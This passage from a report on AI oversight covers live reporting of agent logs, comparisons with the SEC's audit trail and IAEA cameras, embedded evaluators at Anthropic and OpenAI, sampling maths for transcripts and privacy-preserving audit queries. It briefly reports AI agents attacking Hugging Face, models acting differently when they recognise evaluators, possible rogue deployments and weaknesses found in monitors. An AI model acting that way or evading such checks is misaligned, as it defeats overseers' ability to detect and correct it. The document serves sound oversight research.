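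| What happens | What the outside body receives | What it can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Events 1 to 10 | All the numbered events arrived |
| The network loses event 7 | Events 1 to 6 and 8 to 10 | Event 7 is missing |
| The network loses event 10 | Events 1 to 9, then "still running, latest number 10" | Event 10 is missing |
| The harness never numbers the email | Events 1 to 9 | Nothing is wrong |

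In the second and third cases, the outside body can ask the operator to send the missing event again. In the last case, the harness gives the number 7 to the next action instead, so the numbering has no gap. The outside body receives the same sequence of nine messages it would if there had been only nine actions. It could discover the missing email only from another source, such as the mail gateway's count.

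Heartbeats also let the outside body tell an idle agent from a broken connection. If one normally arrives every minute, two or three minutes of silence is a good reason to call the operator. The program that numbers the events should send the heartbeats itself, because a separate program could keep sending them after the logging had crashed.

An operator with a thousand agents also needs to tell the outside body which ones should be reporting. An agent that was never listed has no sequence numbers and sends no heartbeats, so nobody would notice that it wasn't reporting.

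### What should happen when the link fails

When the system loses contact with the outside body, an operator can stop it or let it continue and store the records for later delivery. Shaw's logging system offers a similar choice when it can't write an entry.

Stopping the system whenever the connection fails guarantees that nothing happens unreported, but it makes the system only as reliable as the connection. If the connection works 99.9% of the time, the system would be down for almost nine hours a year. That would be a nuisance for the firm in the email dispute and could be dangerous for a hospital.

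If the system keeps running while the link is down, the operator can rewrite the stored records until the link returns. An operator that wanted to hide something could also disconnect the link first. Storage space is rarely an obstacle. At 512 bytes per entry, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, an agent that writes one entry per second would fill about 44 MB a day.

During an outage, the best rule for most operators is probably to let actions that are easy to undo, such as drafting a document, continue, but hold those that are hard to reverse, such as sending external emails or moving money. The harness queues records of the continuing actions with their original sequence numbers. After an agreed time, perhaps an hour, all actions stop. Throughout the outage, the operator can send a checkpoint every minute over a backup mobile connection to expose any later rewriting of the queue.

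### Securities trading: the Consolidated Audit Trail

American financial regulators already run a very large reporting system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which is a central database of orders and trades. Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) calls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 the impetus for the CAT. Nearly $1 trillion of stock market value vanished within minutes that day. Regulators then had to piece together events from separate sources, which the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes as cumbersome and error-prone. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, ordered the CAT in 2012. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reported that it was fully in place in July 2024.

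Brokers and exchanges report every time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The central system links these reports into a single history for each order. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it, so each report is a partial check on the other. In that respect, the CAT is better than a stream that only one company writes.

The CAT is much slower than its purpose might suggest:

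| Deadline, Eastern Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day 1 after the trade, 8 a.m. | Firms report their events |
| Day 1, noon | The central system tells firms about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms send corrections |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected, linked data |

Regulators can use the CAT to reconstruct a flash crash or find traders who place orders they intend to cancel, but not to stop a crash that lasts less than an hour.

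The system has also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) puts the original 2025 budget at about $249 million and attributes the increase mainly to growth in trading. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. These figures exclude what firms spend preparing their own reports.

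But each event costs very little. The CAT processed 154 trillion events in 2024, and its cloud fees were $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events, down from $1.25 in 2022.

Getting accurate data has been harder. FINRA fined Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, $1 million for reporting failures that ran from June 2020 to August 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024). The firm got certain fields wrong in about 42.2 billion events. FINRA also fined Goldman Sachs $1.4 million for inaccurate reports of 36.6 billion events (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Neither fine is large enough to worry a company of that size. Citadel's errors equal only about 0.01% of the events the CAT received from 2022 to 2024, so they don't make the database useless. But they show that a firm can send a regulator wrong information for four years, even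 when the central system checks the data as it arrives.

### Nuclear sites: cameras that the inspectors own

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It installs its own cameras, radiation detectors and seals at nuclear sites, so it produces records as well as receiving them.

The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes cameras that encrypt their data and have housings that show signs of tampering if someone tries to open them. The cameras take a picture every second in some places and every ten minutes or more in others. A storage site can use the longer interval because moving its material requires a crane, which would show up even in infrequent pictures. Software picks out the images with movement, and inspectors compare them with what the site's operator has declared. Cameras can't see radiation, so separate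 detectors track the material itself.

Seals protect both the material and the monitoring equipment. One type sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre. An interruption in the pulses shows that someone opened the loop, and the seal records the time and duration of every opening. Site staff are allowed to open and close some of these seals, and inspectors later compare the record with the declared work.

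Reporting delays vary between sites. Some equipment transmits data in real time, while other devices store it until an inspector visits. A battery-powered detector attached to a container of spent fuel can collect data for up to eight weeks. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in a trial at the Mochovce power plant in Slovakia, cameras took a picture every five minutes and a satellite link delivered the images daily. *Ahaus field test remote data transmission phase II* (1998), a paper on an earlier German trial, gives the complete delivery of authentic data to IAEA headquarters as the most important requirement.

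Smartt writes in *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* that remote monitoring has spread because it reduces the effort and cost of inspections. She lists the main obstacles as the reluctance of some states, data security, and unreliable power and communications. Only 137 of the 1,314 nuclear facilities and other locations under IAEA safeguards were monitored remotely, according to American Nuclear Society figures that appear to be from 2018. Inspectors also spent 13,612 days in the field, so the equipment supplements their visits but hasn't replaced them.

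The equipment's greatest weakness is that it needs the host country's cooperation. In January 2016 the IAEA first used its online enrichment monitor, which measures uranium enrichment in real time, at Natanz in Iran. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) describes how that kind of access was later lost. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency has never been able to inspect an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

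When a camera at a site stops working, the IAEA has good reason to raise the alarm, but it can't tell from the failure what is happening there. An AI company would be easier to deal with than a country, because a law could require the company to shut down any agent whose reports stop, though the regulator would still need to know which agents exist.

### What exists for AI in 2026

No frontier developer appears to stream its agents' activity logs to a regulator. The laws in Europe, California and New York don't require it, and no company seems to have announced that it does so voluntarily, although a confidential arrangement is possible.

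Private services already receive live records from AI agents, so sending the data is technically routine. LangSmith, for example, collects step-by-step records of what a customer's agent did so that developers can find faults. But the operator is the customer, and it decides what to send and who can read it. An auditor could rely on such a service only if the contract barred the operator from deleting records and gave the auditor direct access.

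Stein and colleagues suggest governments could begin with voluntary data sharing. The British and American AI safety institutes had already agreed with leading developers to test models before release, and those agreements could expand to cover data from models in use. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up than a legal duty, but companies are less likely to join if they have more to hide.

The Paris Call, published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the governments and companies that signed it to information sharing and early warning systems. It covers serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and signs that serious harm may be coming. Companies could share this information with governments or with one another. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies that signed on 9 November 2026, including the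 United Kingdom, France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

Under a working scheme, if one company discovered that its agents had found a way to disable their logging, its competitors could check their own systems the same day. But the declaration only recognises the value of sharing such information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". It sets no deadline for an alert and doesn't say who would receive one. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

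Even a stronger version would be self-reporting, because a company would send an alert only after noticing an incident and deciding it was serious.

### Objections

**False alarms.** If a monitoring firm receives a million events a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the firm gets 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them takes more than ten people working full shifts, and tired staff may dismiss a real alarm too. The firm can reduce the work by grouping alerts from the same agent run. It can also respond immediately only to clear violations, such as an external email sent without permission, and leave subtler problems to periodic audits. However, these measures also mean that live monitoring will miss some problems.

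The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows that a central system can receive hundreds of billions of events a day at an affordable cost per event. An agent's records are harder to handle because one entry may contain a whole document, while a trading event has a fixed set of fields. Storing the text is probably a smaller problem than reading it, for which the outside body would need its own AI models.

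**Surveillance.** Agents read private email and carry out personal errands, so records of their activity often reveal details of their users' lives. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or AI companies could abuse these records. In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on a similar risk, that someone at a regulator might use the CAT to target a person out of political or personal hostility. In January it had already removed the requirement to collect customers' names, addresses and birth dates. The CAT now identifies each customer by a code, and regulators have to ask the broker separately for the customer's identity.

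This is a good model for the basic details of an agent's actions, such as the time, the tool and the size of a payment, but it works less well for the text of emails, which often names the people involved. The simplest solution is to send only the basic details and a hash live, and to leave the text with the operator until an auditor has a reason to see it. The drawback is that the operator could then lose the text.

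A body that collects logs from every AI company would be a tempting target for thieves and foreign governments. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* shows that the securities industry, which SIFMA represents, has raised data risks with the SEC for years. The CAT's rules require encryption, multi-factor login and limits on which staff can see the data, and the SEC now allows data to be deleted after three years. An AI scheme could also spread the records among several recipients or encrypt them under a split key. None of these measures removes the risk, which is a strong argument against sending full content unless the outside body needs to read it immediately.

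### Assumption summary

The operator's software must record events accurately and send all of them. The outside body must also be honest, since it has to preserve and act on what it receives. If the outside body owns the recording equipment, as the IAEA does, the auditor depends less on the operator's software but still needs to know that every relevant action happens where the equipment can record it.

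The operator can defeat this arrangement by colluding with the outside body, which could delete records or ignore alarms. The operator can also defeat it alone by leaving events out of the stream.

A failure is missing from the outside copy if the harness never numbered the event or if the agent was never on the list of systems that report. If the operator sends only alerts, the copy also lacks any violation that the operator's software doesn't recognise.

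## Outside evaluators work inside the company and read its logs

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and records. Embedded evaluators can search for information themselves, whereas under live reporting an outside body usually sees only what the operator's software sends it. Several leading AI companies agreed to admit such evaluators in 2026, on terms that differ in what the evaluators may read and publish.

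### The case for embedding evaluators

An embedded evaluator can decide what to examine as the audit proceeds, while an auditor who asks for an exported log has to decide what to request before seeing any of it. In the email dispute, if an evaluator at the firm found an hour missing from the authorization log, they could ask the IT department about it, read the paperwork for the storage move and check which other files were affected. An outside auditor would have to request each of those records, and the firm would learn from the requests what the auditor suspected.

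Evaluators inside the company can also notice missing records more easily. Suppose the software that assigns computers to training jobs lists 40 jobs for October, but the company has transcripts for only 37. The evaluator can ask for the other three. Engineers keep the job list for their own purposes, so it serves as a second record. An auditor who received only the transcripts might not know the list existed.

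Employees can point auditors to undocumented problems. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. And models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that tests of the final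 model could not have caught problems like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

Some evidence for the point about tests comes from an August 2026 experiment, described by Krywko, in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. Logs of ordinary work are therefore useful evidence alongside test results.

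Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers should be able to make about whether a model tries to subvert their control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is about every action the model took, so by Zhao's proof the company's own logs aren't enough to support it. Evaluators would also need a reason to believe the logs are complete, and they are more likely to find one if they work inside the company.

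The fourth claim is easier to test because evaluators can try to evade the monitors, which helps show how much the monitors miss. A METR staff member spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, on part of the company's monitoring and security systems, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks.

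### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR therefore relied heavily on information that the companies had prepared, and had little opportunity to search their systems itself.

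METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, but no company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't make such deployments highly robust.

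METR disclosed weaknesses in this arrangement. Any company could leave without public notice before it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any companies started besides the four that finished. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and says its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

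### The September pledges and the Forum's conditions

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Krywko reports that Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to verify the slowdown. Evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly promised employee-level access the same day.

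Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except where it would expose sensitive data belonging to customers or other third parties. That access would include private conversations with staff. A company could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators could take concerns directly to the company's board.

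The other conditions cover independence from the company, the use of several evaluation organisations, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The letter is not binding, but readers can use it as a standard for judging the agreements that followed.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording is much weaker than "employee-level access", because a company could presumably satisfy it by sending documents to an auditor who never entered the building.

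### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto publication. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

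The absence of a veto was a change from METR's earlier arrangement with Anthropic. Five days after the announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had held the right to veto that review and to redact any part of it. Before the new terms, METR had agreed to write the review using only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions while the company was checking the text.

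In November METR published two assessments based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding the company had reason to dislike.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

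On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- **Apollo** examines the four claims about subversion. It can see selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors have flagged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months.
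- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside the models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a type of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. It can read the transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
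- **Transluce** checks how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts for six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI can't quietly turn down an awkward request.

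| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | Who chose the evaluators | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Internal models and information the companies shared | METR ran the pilot, and companies chose to join | METR, but companies approved non-public facts |
| METR's October review for Anthropic | One internal report | Anthropic | Anthropic could veto it |
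| METR inside Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce, but with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

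### Why AI models have to do most of the reading

A large training run can produce far more text than a team of six could read. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the material an outside review might cover: transcripts from training, the scores the model received, saved snapshots of the model from different stages, and the way the developer responded to warning signs. (AI developers call these snapshots checkpoints, but they have nothing to do with the signed hashes of a log.)

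At OpenAI, METR can also sample new outputs from snapshots of the run it is assessing, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, to test whether something odd in a transcript happens again. Suppose evaluators have enough computing power for AI models to read 400 million *tokens* a minute. A token is a piece of text that averages roughly three quarters of an English word, so this is about 300 million words. It would take 1.2 million people, each reading 250 words a minute, to read that much in the same time.

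An AI model can first read every transcript and flag those that seem to show misconduct, which people then examine. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because otherwise they can't tell how much the model misses.

Evaluators working this way depend on the company for computing power as well as files. OpenAI, for example, is paying for the computing in Transluce's pilot. If a company cut an evaluator's capacity from 400 million tokens a minute to 400,000, a day's reading would take nearly three years, even if the evaluator had access to every transcript. Evaluators should therefore agree on capacity with the company in advance and disclose any shortfall.

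### How many transcripts to read

If evaluators can't read everything, they can read a random sample. Let *p* be the share of transcripts that show serious misconduct and *n* the number in the sample. The chance that one random transcript is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one bad transcript is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one transcript in 10,000 shows serious misconduct, a sample of 30,000 has a 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one. When a small fraction *p* of transcripts show misconduct, a 95% chance takes a sample of about 3/*p*. The last column below assumes that a transcript averages 50,000 tokens and that AI models read 400 million tokens a minute.

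| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 23 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Under 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | About 6 hours |

One person would need about 38 years of full-time work to read the 30,000 transcripts in the middle row.

A sample of transcripts can miss rare misconduct. If evaluators find none in 30,000 transcripts, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. But a company that produces 10 million transcripts a month could still have nearly 1,000 that show misconduct.

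The calculation assumes that the reader always recognises misconduct. If an AI reader misses half of the bad transcripts, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 78%, and the evaluators would need 60,000 transcripts to get back to 95%. If the reader wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts, people will have to check about 300 false alarms to find an expected three real cases.

The sample also has to be random across all the transcripts. Suppose all the misconduct is in one of 1,000 training jobs. Evaluators who choose 30 jobs at random and read 1,000 transcripts from each will read 30,000 transcripts but have only a 3% chance of choosing the job with the misconduct. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is limited to one very large run, so finding no misconduct there would be little evidence about the other runs.

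Finally, the set of transcripts has to be complete. If the company has left out every bad transcript, evaluators won't find one however many they sample. Evaluators who work inside the company can check the set against job lists, computing bills and what staff remember before they rely on the 95% figure. Transluce's agreement gives it "a large number" of transcripts but doesn't specify who picks them. If OpenAI picks them, Transluce can use them to show that a problem exists, but not to estimate how common it is.

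Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples don't help evaluators anticipate new problems. A sample from October can show only what models did in October, so evaluators also need to run experiments.

### Complaints about scope

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

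OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. The company also has an ordinary security reason to limit access, since each additional person who can read its internal messages could leak them.

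The rule about conversations is probably a bigger problem than the limits on documents. An employee who knows that a monitor was switched off for a weekend may be the only person who would tell an evaluator to look at that weekend. Many employees will keep quiet if they must first be identified to OpenAI. Slack messages would be similarly useful because staff write them while events are happening, usually without thinking about an audit.

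Even so, evaluators with six weeks and selected records can answer narrow questions, such as whether a particular test measures what OpenAI thinks it does. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If that assessment has the same limits, it will be harder to defend them as the early problems of a new programme.

Other critics worry that evaluators will grow too close to the company's staff. Chiodo says that auditors who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was likely to lead to "cultural capture". A company could rotate evaluators regularly to reduce this risk, but new ones would need weeks to learn its systems, and much of an evaluator's value comes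 from knowing those systems well.

There may also be too few qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

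### Vetoes and redactions

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could accelerate other AI developers, which is plausible because the assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

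Redactions prevent readers from fully checking an evaluator's conclusions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on questions where experts might disagree. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because few companies would let outsiders publish their trade secrets, and an agreement that ruled out redactions would probably give evaluators much less access.

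Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists can then form their own views, and competitors can copy methods that work. Publishing evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, people can't easily tell a tough investigation from a friendly one, and companies will find it easier to hire friendly evaluators.

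A veto is more damaging than a redaction. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews and three are unfavourable. If the companies veto those three, the public sees seven favourable reviews and cannot tell that there were others. The favourable reviews also become less informative, even if every word in them is true. When a company redacts a report and the evaluator can say so, readers at least know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

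OpenAI's terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although dangerous behaviour during internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Under the same terms, the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public won't see them.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, as in the earlier example, Apollo could publish this if the monitor's log showed the gap. If the log was missing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but is least helpful when the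 records are incomplete.

### Laws that require audits

All these agreements are voluntary, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose not to renew them. Illinois has gone furthest towards changing this. The Transparency Coalition reports that SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission a yearly independent audit, and sets rules on access, retention and publication of the results. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year, which gives auditors specific commitments to check.

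In California, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit. Evaluators who work inside Californian companies may have to register, depending on how the state interprets "audit". Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

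An auditor could carry out an annual audit largely from documents that the company supplies, without a permanent presence there. The main advantage of a legally required audit is that the company can't skip it after a bad year, even if it stops inviting outside evaluators. Embedded evaluators could provide more depth between audits.

### Assumption summary

The evaluators must be honest and competent, because the public often can't see the evidence behind their conclusions. The operator must also give them access to its real systems and complete records. Evaluators with broad access can partly check this themselves, but those with narrower access depend more on the operator's honesty.

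The operator can defeat this arrangement by colluding with the evaluators, who could ignore a problem or understate it. The operator may also be able to defeat it alone by restricting what evaluators read, whom they talk to or what they publish.

Outside evaluators have no evidence of a failure if the harness never logged it and no employee they can speak to knows about it. They may never look for failures in systems outside the agreed scope. If the company can veto their report, a failure they do find may still not become public.

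## Can auditors check logs without seeing everything in them?

Embedded evaluators read transcripts because some misconduct shows up nowhere else, but a transcript may contain a customer's documents or a company's unreleased work. Many audit questions can be answered with a number or a yes or no. An auditor can sometimes get such an answer, and a reason to believe it, without reading the log.

### What each side is worried about

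Suppose the firm in the email dispute keeps a list of approved tools, and its agents completed 10,000 runs last month. An auditor asks how many of those runs used an unapproved tool. The log shows 37, but the true number is 40 because the harness failed to log the tool call in three other runs.

The firm has good reasons not to hand over all 10,000 transcripts, which contain customers' private data, the firm's trade secrets and details of internal systems that would help an attacker. An AI company has even more to protect, because its logs could also contain information about model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four categories and places this kind of information in the most sensitive one.

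Auditors object that an operator who decides what to withhold also chooses the evidence. The firm could withhold the 37 runs that used unapproved tools, claiming they involved legal advice, and supply the other 9,963 transcripts. Those transcripts would all be genuine, but the auditor would find no unapproved tools in them.

The operator wants to keep the contents of the logs private, and the auditor wants the search to cover every run. A program that searches every run and releases only a number could satisfy both, if the auditor had reason to trust the program.

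### Simple ways to reveal less

The simplest remedy is to share fewer fields. The auditor needs only each run's number, its date and the names of the tools it called to answer the question about tools. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party only as many records, and as much detail, as it needs for a legitimate purpose. They also suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve access to records that identify a particular person.

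The firm can also replace names with codes. The codes shouldn't be plain hashes of the names, because anyone with a staff list could hash every name and look for matches. If each employee keeps the same code all month, an auditor can see that one person approved nearly all the external emails, but may also be able to work out who that person is from their pattern of work. Changing the codes every day makes it harder to do either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes this as an unsolved conflict, in which investigators need to link events across agents and time but privacy requires unlinking them.

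Summary statistics reveal less, but two together can expose one person. If an auditor counts 37 runs that used an unapproved tool, then excludes one employee's only run and counts 36, that employee's run must have used one. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that adding or removing any one run changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. For a count, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the average error is 2, so for the count of 37 the auditor would usually see a number between 34 and 40.

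Differential privacy suits questions about rates better than questions about compliance. Differentially private results are accurate enough to show whether unapproved tools are common, but because of the added noise, auditors can't reliably tell whether there were no violations or one, and one violation is enough to refute a claim that every run complied.

An operator that redacts a document can let an outsider check what it removed. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions in the public version. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer depend only on Anthropic's.

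Finally, the operator can delete logs after a fixed period. This helps protect privacy because deleted logs can't be stolen, but it also makes them unavailable for later audits. Chan and colleagues point out that some effects of agents appear only after a long time, possibly after the agent has stopped running.

### Data-protection law and promises to store nothing

Agents often handle personal data, so their logs may contain it too. Chan and colleagues write that if an agent has access to files that identify people, its logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR generally lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose.

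For high-risk systems, the AI Act's minimum retention period probably justifies keeping logs for that long. The Act sets no such minimum for an ordinary email agent, so its operator would need another justification for keeping a year of customers' messages in case an auditor asks for them.

Some operators have also promised business customers that they will keep no logs. According to Chan and colleagues, others have promised to keep data within the customer's own cloud account or to let customers choose when to delete logs. An operator that keeps such a promise may have no transcripts to give an auditor, and handing over any it does have would break the promise.

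If the contract allows it, the provider could keep only tool names and call times. The customer could instead keep the log and deal directly with the auditor. The provider could also count unapproved tools as the agent runs, then delete everything except the total. Nobody could recheck that total later, so the auditor would need good evidence about the program that produced it.

### Running an approved query on the operator's data

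OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes software that lets an auditor send a question to the data. OpenMined, a non-profit, argues that outside auditors often get more access than they need. Applied to the question about tools, its method works like this:

1. The firm puts its log on a server, along with a mock log that has the same columns and size but made-up contents.
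2. The auditor downloads the mock log and uses it to write and test a program that counts runs with an unapproved tool.
3. The auditor submits the program to the firm.
4. The firm's staff read the code, run it on the real log and approve the request.
5. The auditor downloads the answer, 37.

The US government uses a similar procedure for confidential statistics. Researchers work on a secure computer at a federal data centre and leave without their results. A staff member then reviews the project, runs the code and sends the output.

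The firm's reviewers have to check that the program doesn't smuggle out data. This is easy if the program can return only a whole number from 0 to 10,000, which carries less information than two characters of text. It is much harder if the program returns a long table or a written summary.

OpenMined demonstrates the method on a small log of prompts and replies from GPT-2, an old language model, but doesn't report what an audit costs. Counting tool names takes an ordinary computer very little time, so most of the cost would be staff time spent writing and reviewing the code.

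OpenMined acknowledges that in its simplest setup the auditor must trust that the log on the server is genuine. The auditor must also trust the answer, because the firm runs the program and could report 5 when the result was 37. In the tutorial, the data owner sees the result before releasing it, so a firm that disliked the answer could reject the request and blame the code. The parties could prevent this by agreeing, before anyone runs the program, that the answer will be released. OpenMined lists more elaborate setups that verify the result, and says the most advanced would make faking an audit very difficult.

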